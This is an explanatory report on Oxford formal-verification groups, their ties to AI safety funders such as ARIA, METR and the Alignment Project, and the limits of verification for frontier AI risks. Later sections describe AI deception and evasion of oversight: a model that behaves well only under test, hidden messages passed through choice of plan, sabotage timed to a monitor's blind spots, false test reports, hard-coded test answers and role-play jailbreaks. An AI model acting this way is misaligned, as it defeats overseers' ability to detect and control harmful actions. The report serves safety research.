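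Mirco Giacobbe was a postdoc with Abate from 2019 to 2021, then became an assistant professor at Birmingham. With Abate and Edwards he wrote *Neural Abstractions* (2022), which replaces complicated equations of motion with a ReLU network whose error has a proven limit. The network here is the simpler model, whereas Adams and colleagues started with a network and turned it into a finite model. Other former postdocs of Abate's now teach at Imperial, Aberdeen and the Technical University of Denmark.

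### Offshoot or partner?

Mathiesen now works at Oxford. His latest paper, *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026), written with Nazeri, Soudjani and Abate, reduces the number of probabilities that an interval model needs. If a robot's state has four coordinates, each divided into 20 ranges, the robot might move to any of 160,000 cells. But if the noise in each coordinate is independent, the team can estimate 20 probability intervals per coordinate, 80 in all, and combine them by multiplication.

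The same data give tighter estimates when there are fewer probabilities to estimate. On five simulated systems, including a pendulum and a robot with four coordinates, the guaranteed probability of success was up to 25 percentage points higher than with an ordinary interval model, and memory use fell by a factor of up to 23. The method needs a known limit on how quickly the motion can change from one state to another, but not the equations of motion or the distribution of the noise. A gust of wind that pushes a robot forwards and sideways at once could break the independence assumption.

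Delft is better described as Oxford's partner in an exchange than as its offshoot. Laurenti took his training and his interest in Bayesian networks from Oxford, and HERALD's project on these networks is the strongest reason to call his group an offshoot. But the work on finite models drew on research that Abate had done at Berkeley and Delft, and probably on what Lahijanian had learned before 2015. Oxford's main contribution to that work was employing or training Abate, Lahijanian and Laurenti at the same time. Delft had its own verification researchers in Mazo's group, paid for HERALD itself, and has since trained a researcher whom Oxford hired.

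## Which people and funders connect these groups to the frontier AI safety community?

Alessandro Abate's group at Oxford is much closer than Marta Kwiatkowska's to the frontier AI safety community, meaning the researchers, institutes, company teams and funders concerned with severe risks from the most capable general-purpose AI systems. This comparison counts a connection as strong if a safety institute pays for a student's doctorate or a postdoc leaves to help run a safety funder's programme. Organising a workshop together is weaker evidence. Using the same words is weaker still, because "safety" can mean that a classifier keeps recognising a stop sign or that people keep control of a system more capable than they are.

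### Abate's students and postdocs

OXCAV, Abate's group, lists three doctoral students as affiliates of the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large risks to humanity, including those from advanced AI. Two entries fit Joar Skalse and Lewis Hammond. The identity of the third, a student in Engineering Science, is unclear. The institute belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, not the Department of Computer Science. It closed on 16 April 2024 after 19 years, with a statement that referred to "increasing administrative headwinds" from the faculty, according to *The Misfit Prodigy*.

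The institute funded Skalse's doctorate and Abate supervised it, according to AIhub's *Joar Skalse*. This is the most direct link at Oxford, because money from the safety community paid for research inside a verification group. Skalse finished in 2025, a year after the institute closed. He then co-founded and ran the start-up Deducto and is now a postdoc in technical AI safety, according to King's College London's *Joar Skalse*.

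His main subject, however, was reward learning, in which a program infers what people want from what they do. The program has to assume something about how people choose, and the assumption may be wrong. Suppose someone picks coffee over tea three times out of four. A standard model sets the ratio of the two probabilities equal to

e^(βd),

where d is how much more the person values coffee, and β is how consistently they choose what they value. If β is 1, then d is ln 3, or about 1.1. If the person is really only half as consistent, d is about 2.2. The program still learns that coffee comes first, but it underestimates the preference by half, so an assistant that weighs the drink against its price might buy the wrong one. Skalse and Abate studied mistaken assumptions of this kind in a paper that won an outstanding paper award at AAAI 2023, a general AI conference with 8,777 submissions that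 year.

The group also won a best paper award in December 2022, at a workshop on machine learning safety, for research on side effects. These are unintended damage an agent does while carrying out its task, such as a robot knocking over a vase on its way to the door. The paper used penalties for an agent's impact on its surroundings to prevent such damage while still letting the agent finish its task. Side effects are one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Kwiatkowska's team, a different Oxford verification group, had cited only in passing in 2016.

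Lewis Hammond studies safety and cooperation among several AI agents. The University of Oxford's page *Lewis Hammond* lists him as research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation and an affiliate of the Center for the Governance of AI. The foundation is a charity that began with a $15 million endowment, as Hammond wrote in 2022, when he was a doctoral student. He was still its research director in September 2026, according to *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026). The foundation's first chief executive, Brigit Goebelbecker, came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

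Hammond and James Fox, another of Abate's doctoral students, led a prize-winning 2023 paper on games in which players may forget what they knew. Fox has also worked for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to the University of Oxford's *James Fox*. Since all three students had ties to outside institutes, they may have brought much of the group's interest in extreme risks with them.

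Abate has some interest in existential risk from AI, but he is more cautious about it than Hammond. The "FLI" beside his name on the group's list stands for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. The institute's *AI Existential Safety Community* page lists him among its faculty members. In his profile there, Abate says his concern comes from verification, which taught him the importance of assurance in aircraft and critical infrastructure. He calls thinking about existential risks now "admittedly perhaps draconian", but adds that engineers should be aware of how far AI might develop. Hammond writes on the institute's *Lewis Hammond* page that AI broadly more capable than humans may pose an existential risk that needs immediate attention.

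*Games for AI-Control*, which OXCAV presented at a workshop in 2024, is directly about frontier AI. AI control is the study of how to get useful work safely from a model that may be trying to cause harm. The paper treats a safety test as a game between the people who design the safeguards and an adversary who plays the part of the model. Abate's co-authors included Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, the nonprofit where much of the research on AI control began.

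Agustín Martínez Suñé moved from the group to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, where he is now the science and technology lead on the Safeguarded AI programme. The programme also funds Abate. According to his website, Martínez Suñé has a doctorate in formal methods from Buenos Aires and held a fellowship at the London Initiative for Safe AI in 2024. He also proposed SafePlanBench, a set of planning problems for language models in which a robot has to move objects between rooms without breaking certain rules. It was meant to test whether models break rules more often when the rules make planning computationally harder. Six donations on the funding site Manifund raised $1,975, which mostly paid for access to models. He reported in *Agustín Martinez Suñé* that an ARIA grant later absorbed the project.

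### Hjalmar Wijk

The clearest link from Kwiatkowska's group is Hjalmar Wijk, her doctoral student from 2020 to 2022. He withdrew from Oxford to join METR and is now its chief scientist, according to METR's *Hjalmar Wijk*. METR describes itself as a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. Wijk works out which AI abilities could make a catastrophe possible, and so which ones evaluators should test.

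He has also worked on AI risk at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, so his interest in the subject may not have come from Kwiatkowska's group. The University of Oxford list gives no topic for his unfinished doctorate. There is also no sign that METR took methods from the group. METR has mostly measured what agents can do by giving them tasks, from small code edits to AI research, which verification researchers would call testing rather than proof.

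Wijk is the only one of the 26 recent members of Kwiatkowska's group known to have taken a job at an organisation devoted to frontier risks. Of the others, Emanuele La Malfa comes closest, since the AI Safety Fund helps fund one of the institutes where he works. Clare Lyle's research at DeepMind was on a different subject.

### Safeguarded AI

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme has funded more people from these groups than any other safety programme. In the programme's original thesis, ARIA imagined advanced AI improving science and medicine and "safeguarding humanity from disaster". To use AI safely in a power grid, for example, experts would first write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise requirement, such as a limit on the probability of a blackout. An AI would then produce a controller and a proof that the controller meets the requirement in the model. A much simpler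 program would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that wrote it. Skalse and Abate had proposed this approach with David "davidad" Dalrymple, the programme's first director, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024).

ARIA lists 22 projects on the underlying theory. Abate, Nobuko Yoshida and Sam Staton lead the three at Oxford, though Yoshida's has closed. Two more went to Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham and Radu Calinescu at York, both former Oxford postdocs. Calinescu worked in Kwiatkowska's group. The list also includes Vanessa Kosoy's project on a learning theory of AI safety, so ARIA has funded alignment researchers as well as verification academics.

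Abate's project, SAINT, is about certifying AI agents that act in the world. Giacobbe's is about supermartingale certificates, which the two had already worked on together. Like the barrier functions that Abate and Laurenti studied, these certificates assign a number to each state and limit how that number can change on average. Earlier certificates covered simple requirements, such as avoiding an accident or eventually reaching a goal. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024), in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, extended them to a much broader class, including combinations of tasks that a system must repeat forever.

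Suppose a robot in an endless corridor must keep returning to its dock. At each step away from the dock, it moves one metre closer with probability 0.8 and one metre further with probability 0.2. The certificate is the distance to the dock, which falls by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 metres per step on average. Since a distance can't fall below zero, the probability that the robot stays away forever is zero. When the robot reaches the dock, it has met the requirement, so the certificate may rise again by a limited amount. The same argument then applies to the next trip. This proves that the robot returns infinitely often with probability one, even though it has infinitely many possible positions.

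The paper appeared in May 2024, so ARIA probably chose people who were already working on the problem. It probably did the same with its next awards, which went to practical applications. In April 2025 it funded nine teams, two of them led by Oxford researchers, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*.

Yoshida and Dave Parker lead one of these projects, which uses Parker's model checker PRISM to analyse AI that manages business processes. An insurer, for example, might want a limit on the probability that a large claim gets paid without a person's approval. The team planned to work with companies and to compare AI products against safety benchmarks.

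The other project, SAGEflex, belongs to Thomas Morstyn and Jakob Foerster in Engineering Science. Britain's power grid will need to coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries, too many for a traditional central controller. Agents could instead learn to make local decisions that work well together, but grid operators have not adopted this method because it lacks safety guarantees. The team is writing safety requirements, test problems and software to help provide them. Like the PRISM project, SAGEflex addresses an industrial use of AI, not the loss of control over a frontier model.

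### ARIA changes direction

ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single organisation to develop the AI for the programme, with applications due by 1 October 2025 (ARIA, 2025), but it then cancelled the award. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), published on 28 November, Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. METR's measurements showed the same trend. He thought ARIA would probably have chosen no team, because many of the abilities it wanted to fund would soon arrive anyway.

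The agency decided to expand its proof tools instead, and to apply them to software and hardware as well as physical machines. Dalrymple's leading example was a firewall with a proof that it works. He also expected AI companies to train models on the tools, because a proof is harder to cheat than a test. An AI asked to write a sorting program could pass ten tests by storing the right answers in the program. A proof has to cover every possible list, so a proof checker would reject this program.

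ARIA also changed the applications it funds. Its *Safeguarded AI* explains that the agency dropped the planned second phase for physical systems but let the first-phase projects finish, with possible extensions for a few. The two Oxford teams therefore lost the chance to compete for that follow-on funding. ARIA has since given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects. It is unconfirmed whether an Oxford group leads any of them.

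ARIA still listed Abate's project as active and said that contracts for theory and tools would not change. But the new emphasis is a better fit for researchers who verify software than for those who verify neural networks. If an AI writes a firewall and proves it correct, the proof covers only the firewall, not the AI's own neural network.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. The project aims to make advanced AI systems follow human intentions and stay under human control. By February 2026, new backers had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Anthropic, Microsoft and ARIA are also backers. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted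 101 and funded 60.

Xiaowei Huang of Liverpool won one of the grants. His 2026–27 project will develop methods to estimate how often AI agents fail in rare but serious ways, such as deceiving people or being jailbroken, which means a user gets around the model's safeguards. His is the only award confirmed so far for a current or former member of these groups.

The fund was looking for newcomers, so the grant doesn't show that Huang already belonged to the alignment field. Its call for applications, UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, invited people who were "just beginning to explore" the subject. For example, economists at Yale and MIT won a grant to study how rules and incentives affect AI systems. Huang did have some relevant experience. In 2023–24, he collaborated on a project about safeguarding language models, with funding from the Alan Turing Institute.

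The AI Security Institute has also funded Philip Torr, whose group helped develop the branch-and-bound approach to verification. He, Adel Bibi and Adam Mahdi are studying the safety of AI agents that use a computer on someone's behalf, for example to send emails or make bank payments. The team wants to find ways to attack, evaluate and eventually certify these agents. Bibi leads the project, one of 20 that received seed grants of up to £200,000, according to Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*. Another grant went to Nick Hawes, the institute's director, and Ruth Chang of the law faculty, who study how AI can help people make hard choices.

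### Huang's workshops

Huang's contact with the safety community began years before his grant. According to his University of Liverpool home page, he has co-chaired two workshop series every year since 2019, AISafety at IJCAI and SafeAI at AAAI, both of which are general AI conferences. His own list of past events starts with an AI safety workshop at AAAI in 2018 but includes no AISafety or SafeAI workshop after 2022, so his role in later years is unconfirmed.

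Huang's fellow organisers of these workshops in 2020 included Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, and John McDermid, who specialises in the safety of critical software. People concerned with human extinction were therefore choosing papers together with people who certify aircraft and cars.

This contact seems to have had little immediate effect on Huang's research. Until 2022 he published mainly on verification, testing, robustness and safety cases for machines. His papers on the safety of language models came after ChatGPT made such models a popular subject throughout AI. The workshops may have prepared him for that change, but they can't be the main explanation, because so many other researchers made it at the same time.

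### Sums and dates

General science funders paid for most of the research that made these groups known:

| Funding | Funder | Dates | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERIWARE (Kwiatkowska) | European Research Council | 2010–16 | €2.06 million |
| Mobile Autonomy (Newman, Kwiatkowska and others) | EPSRC | From 2015 | £4.99 million |
| FUN2MODEL (Kwiatkowska), Oxford's share | European Research Council | 2019–25 | €2.30 million |
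| Skalse's doctorate (Abate) | Future of Humanity Institute | Finished 2025 | – |
| SAINT (Abate) | ARIA | – | – |
| AI in business processes (Yoshida and Parker) | ARIA | From 2025 | – |
| Safety of computer-operating agents (Bibi, Torr and Mahdi) | AI Security Institute | – | Up to £200,000 |
| Rare failures of AI agents (Huang) | Alignment Project | 2026–27 | £50,000 to £1 million |

A dash marks an unconfirmed date or amount. The range for Huang's grant is the one the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* gives for all the awards. Even at the maximum, his grant and Bibi's would total £1.2 million, about a quarter of the Mobile Autonomy grant. The ARIA projects could narrow the gap. Huang's grant is one of 13 projects on the Liverpool lab's list. Research councils, the defence ministry, the EU or Innovate UK fund most of the others.

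The two kinds of funder increasingly overlap. UK Research and Innovation, EPSRC's parent body, backs the Alignment Project, and Huang names EPSRC as a partner in the fund. The British government now funds alignment research through some of the same bodies that funded work on robots and model checking, so verification researchers can take up alignment without leaving the grant system they know.

The two fields still publish in largely different places. Kwiatkowska's and Huang's best-known work on neural networks appeared at CAV, a verification conference, and Abate's 2006 paper on stochastic systems won its award from a conference on hybrid systems and control. METR writes for governments, companies and the public, and its work includes assessments and investigations of incidents. Both fields publish at general AI conferences such as AAAI, where Skalse won an award. Counting how often each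 field cites the other would test their separation better than listing conferences.

The personal ties to the safety community are older than the safety funding, except for the Future of Humanity Institute's support for Skalse. Huang was organising safety workshops by 2019, and Wijk had left for METR by 2022. ARIA announced Parker's project in April 2025, more than eight years after the Oxford paper that began the work on neural networks. Safety funders were not responsible for that early work, but they may influence what these researchers do next.

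Their support may also be short-lived. The Future of Humanity Institute has closed, and ARIA has dropped the next phase of the applications that Oxford was working on. The AI Security Institute planned another round of the Alignment Project for summer 2026 but later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Wijk, Hammond and Martínez Suñé have gone to work for safety organisations and funders.

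## Can these methods address the risks that frontier AI safety researchers study?

These methods can address those risks only partly. A verifier needs a property written in mathematics and a network small enough to analyse, while frontier safety researchers worry about deception, misuse and loss of control in very large models. Exact verifiers can't handle models of that size. Faster computers would help with size, but they wouldn't solve the other problem, which is that researchers have not agreed on any mathematical property that means "this model does not deceive people".

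Participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop similarly concluded that formal verification scales badly and often can't deal with semantic properties, which depend on what inputs and outputs mean (*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, 2025).

### The size of the network

Katz and colleagues translated 3-SAT into networks to prove that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A claimed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but no known method always finds one quickly.

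The translation takes one more trick besides the small unit that represents an "or" condition. The variables in 3-SAT are 0 or 1, whereas a network's inputs can lie anywhere in between. One solution is to compute

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

for each input x between 0 and 1. The result is zero if x is 0 or 1, and positive otherwise. If the results for all the inputs must add up to zero, every input has to be 0 or 1.

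The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, uses networks of this kind to look for bugs in verifiers, because the organisers know the right answers in advance. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 such networks with up to 100 inputs each. Trying every combination of 100 zeros and ones would take about 10³⁰ runs.

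NP-completeness is a statement about the hardest cases, and real networks are often easier. In 2026 the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The networks were small by current standards:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that could vary |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 6 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
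| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifiers for small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGG-16, a classifier for ImageNet photographs | 138 million | Up to 150,528 |
| GPT-3, a language model from 2020 (not in the competition) | 175 billion | – |

VGG-16 was also the largest network in 2025. It has as many parameters as the ImageNet network that Huang and colleagues searched with DLV in 2016. GPT-3 has about 1,300 times as many parameters, and some openly released language models now have around a trillion.

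The gap is larger than the parameter counts suggest. In some of the VGG-16 problems, only one pixel can change, so the verifier has much less to analyse. The competition also includes transformers, the type of network used in language models, but GPT-3 has over two million times as many parameters as these do. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the α,β-CROWN team cut them to two or three layers and replaced one of the standard operations to make verification feasible. The resulting networks classify only about 60% of small photographs correctly.

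Training a network to be easier to verify helps, but it has drawbacks. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems, but it ran out of time on 2,994. The network with the most timeouts classified 85% of images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could certify its classifications as both correct and robust for only 60% of images.

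### The missing property

One of the competition's benchmarks uses a network with about 4,000 parameters to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. EU law requires the chatbot to disclose that it isn't when asked. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The benchmark's creators reworded each question in several ways and found the smallest box containing all the resulting lists. The verifier must prove that the small network classifies every point in the box as asking whether the chatbot is human.

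Such a proof covers infinitely many points, but it doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers. A user might phrase the question in a way that falls outside every box. The chatbot could also recognise the question and still give a false answer.

Frontier safety researchers ask much broader questions. In *Our priority research areas*, the UK AI Security Institute asks how to stop AI systems from taking actions that threaten collective security, even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. A verifier would need those actions defined as a set of outputs. But an email containing a password is harmless if it goes to the account's owner and a security breach if the same text goes to a thief.

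*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses a requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the person and the world. A weaker requirement is that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but checking this requires finding out what the network believes.

Deception raises the same difficulty. Suppose an AI agent reports that a program passed its tests when it failed. This is a mistake if the agent misread the results, but it may be deception if the agent knew the truth. The report is the same in both cases, so a property of the output alone can't distinguish them.

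Researchers could train a second network to score answers for harm and try to prove that the score stays low. That would give them a mathematical property to verify, but the proof would only cover the score. The second network could have adversarial examples of its own, so a harmful answer could still score low.

FUN2MODEL's researchers hoped to contribute to "provably robust and beneficial AI", according to CORDIS. They could define robustness precisely, but nobody has yet defined "beneficial" as precisely.

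### Testing with a statistical guarantee

On his University of Liverpool home page, Xiaowei Huang calls exact verification the gold standard but says that it "doesn't scale to production networks". His group next worked on mathematical limits on a network's error rate on new data, but these were still loose for large models. Because of these problems with size, he moved towards statistical guarantees, which he now describes as "the practical sweet spot".

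The simplest such guarantee comes from counting failures. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p ≈ 3/n.

A tester who sees no failures in n trials can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is at most about 3/n, because at any higher rate, n trials would all succeed less than 5% of the time. After 300 trials without a failure, the limit is 1%. A limit of one in a million takes about three million trials if none fail, or 4.7 million if one does.

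Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without a test driver intervening. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. The confidence in that limit is only 63%. At 95% confidence, the limit is three per million miles.

A limit of one failure per million requests is not especially strict for a popular AI service, since a service with a billion requests a day would still fail 1,000 times daily. Three million trials are affordable if each is a short question, but they would cost $30 million if each is a $10 agent task.

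Huang's group also uses two methods that give more than an overall failure rate. One of them, randomised smoothing, runs a network on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and at least 97.7% of the copies get the same answer, that majority answer cannot be altered by any change to the input smaller than about 1.0, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input value. The number of parameters affects only how long each run takes. The guarantee covers the majority answer, not the original network's answer, and the property it guarantees is still local robustness.

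Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. A researcher takes 99 examples with known answers, uses the network to score how implausible each correct answer is, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a new question, the set includes every answer whose score is no higher than the 90th. The score of the new question's correct answer is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so the set contains that answer with probability at least 90%. This probability is an average over questions, so if 90% of questions are easy and their sets always contain the right answer, the sets for the other 10% might never contain it.

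### Estimating rare failures

Huang's grant from the Alignment Project is for rare-event estimation, which can need far fewer runs than ordinary testing. One standard method, splitting, divides a failure into stages. Suppose an AI agent can leak a password by opening a file it doesn't need, copying the password into its notes, and sending the notes to a stranger. If each stage happens in one out of 100 runs that reach it, the agent leaks the password once in a million runs. A tester can estimate this in three steps:

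1. Run the agent 10,000 times. It opens the file in about 100 runs. Save its state in each.
2. Start 10,000 runs from the saved states. The agent copies the password in about 100 of them. Save its state again.
3. Start 10,000 runs from these new states. The agent sends the notes in about 100.

Multiplying the three rates gives one in a million. In ideal conditions, the typical error is about 17% after 30,000 runs, while ordinary testing would need about 34 million runs to be as accurate. But the tester has to choose the right stages, because the estimate will be too low if the agent can also leak the password by another route, such as posting a screenshot.

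Importance sampling tests unusual conditions more often than they occur, then corrects the estimated failure rate to account for the difference. Suppose one request in 10,000 uses a role-playing trick to bypass a model's safeguards, the trick works once in 100 attempts, and nothing else causes failures. If all 10,000 test requests use the trick, about 100 will succeed. Multiplying this 1% by the trick's frequency of one in 10,000 gives an overall failure rate of one in a million.

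The correction is only as accurate as the estimated frequency. If the trick spreads online until one request in 100 uses it, the failure rate rises to one in 10,000. The estimate is then wrong by a factor of 100, although the model has not changed. Such changes are likely because an attacker who finds a prompt that works will use it again. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

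A deceptive model could invalidate the calculation by recognising tests and misbehaving only outside them. Three million clean trials would then provide no evidence about its behaviour in use. Rare-event estimation has the same problem, because it also relies on observing the model during tests.

### A proof about the plan

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Skalse and Abate wrote with Dalrymple, Clark Barrett of the *Reluplex* team and others, offers a way around the size problem. As in the Safeguarded AI programme, a program would check whatever an AI proposes before anyone uses it, so the AI can be of any size. The check has three components:

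- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that the proposal meets the specification in the world model.

Suppose an AI plans how to charge a battery that starts at 30°C and must stay below 50°C. In the world model, charging raises the temperature by between 0 and 2°C a minute. The verifier accepts a plan to charge for eight minutes, because the temperature can't exceed 46°C, but rejects a twelve-minute plan, which could reach 54°C. If this battery really warms by only 1°C a minute, the verifier has rejected a safe plan, and the battery charges for less time than it could have.

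Nora Ammann, another co-author, acknowledges in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the approach doesn't seek guarantees about large models themselves. In a comment on her post, Steve Omohundro, also a co-author, agrees that directly verifying transformers of current interest is probably impractical.

Ammann also considers an AI that hides a harmful message in a correct answer. If there are eight equally good plans, its choice of plan can convey three bits of information to an accomplice. She proposes asking for a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. This is a precise defence against one form of deception, but many useful tasks, such as writing a report, have no single correct answer.

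### Is the world model good enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that mathematical proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, whose engineers used formal verification to show that certain faults in the onboard software would not cause it to fail, but proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

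Supporters of verification had recognised this difficulty years earlier. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) explains that programmers can verify ordinary software against a known model of the computer, whereas a robot's designers only partly know its surroundings.

Ammann replies that a world model can be imprecise but still safe to use, provided that its limits include everything that could happen. For the same reason, she says, it doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions. A separate monitor can check whether the limits hold. If an old battery warms by three degrees a minute, the eight-minute plan would take it to 54°C despite the proof. But after one minute the monitor would read 33°C, above the model's limit of 32°C, and could stop the charging.

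Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the paper began, answers that a monitor would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That is too strict, because the monitor checks an assumption the proof depends on. His criticism is fairer when a failure happens too fast to stop or the monitor can't see it.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest including doubt about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

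(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, this is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Dickson expects any guarantees to cover only short periods. Ammann says short periods can be enough if a simple backup controller is always able to take over. If the battery is at 47°C, for example, the verifier needs to prove only that it will still be below 50°C after one more minute of charging, and that it will stay below 50°C if charging then stops.

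Dickson also accuses the approach's supporters of promising a zero failure rate. Martínez Suñé, now at ARIA, replied that the specification can allow a small probability of harm. He is right about the paper, which includes probabilistic limits.

The dispute about biology is harder to settle in the supporters' favour. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Ammann replies that it would be enough to prove that none of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell. That standard would also rule out some useful gene therapies, which she accepts.

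Her test is much simpler than simulating a body, but in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says it is still far beyond current science and compares the task to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The test also covers only one kind of harm. Dickson notes that someone could insert a dangerous sequence directly into a cell's DNA. Omohundro instead proposes a machine that makes only sequences on a list approved by a safety board. Engineers could specify that rule exactly, but the board would have to decide which sequences are safe.

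Ammann doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. She recommends it for subjects that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains, which are similar to the systems that Abate and Kwiatkowska already studied. The approach can therefore make some uses of a dangerous AI safer, but it gives no assurance about an AI that talks freely with people, as current frontier models do.

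### What cheaper proofs change

Dickson predicted that AI would help more with proving than with modelling and specification. The first half of that prediction has come true, as AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of new research results. They also help build verifiers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak used Anthropic's Claude Code to create the verifier Vibecheck in two months. It came second in VNN-COMP 2026 and solved 3,108 problems in the main track, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN.

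Proofs that are easy to produce are most useful when people know exactly what they want. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes training a network to add numbers, automatically extracting a Python program from it, and proving that the program adds any numbers correctly. The specification takes one line because everyone agrees on what addition means, but there is no such definition of a language model's task.

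Even a simple specification can leave something out. Suppose an AI has to write a sorting program and prove that the program's output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the proof is valid. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. A programmer would notice this mistake immediately, but nobody has a complete list of what a definition of "harm" should include. A capable AI searching for the easiest proof might find what the definition leaves out before people do.

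Ammann suggests that AI could also help write specifications by proposing parts of a world model and looking for surprising cases that the current rules allow, while experts check every part. That could make the work much faster, but people would still have to decide whether each surprising case is acceptable, and a deceptive AI could leave out important cases.

Nor do cheaper proofs remove the problem of size. AI may find shortcuts for particular networks, but verification is still NP-complete.

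Machine-checked proofs could make verifiers more trustworthy. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the 2026 competition, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers eventually want every tool that reports that a property holds to produce a proof that others can check.

### Evaluations and monitoring

In 2026, frontier developers still rely mainly on evaluations and monitoring to argue that their models are safe. Testers evaluate a model by giving it tasks that might reveal a dangerous ability or tendency. Monitors, which can be people or other AI systems, watch what a model does in use and try to stop harmful actions. Both methods work on models of any size, and neither needs a formal specification, because the tester or monitor can judge each case. But these judgements can be wrong, and testers and monitors see only some of the possible cases.

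Developers can combine several imperfect safeguards, but the combined failure rate depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. Suppose an agent attempts sabotage in one task out of 10,000, and a monitor misses one attempt in 100. If the misses are random, sabotage succeeds once in a million tasks. If the agent can predict when the monitor will miss something and acts only then, every attempt succeeds, which is once in 10,000 tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues multiply failure rates only when the failures are independent, and independence is hard to show for an agent that might be trying to avoid detection.

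Formal verification could support part of a developer's safety case. Programmers have proved strong guarantees about seL4, the core of an operating system. A similar proof might show that the software confining an AI agent lets it send data only through a channel that a monitor can read. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes better software security but doesn't think it counts as an AI safety agenda. But better security does help answer the AI Security Institute's question about how to stop harmful actions that an AI attempts. Confinement would not stop the agent from using a permitted channel to persuade someone to help it, or from hiding a flaw in code that people asked it to write.
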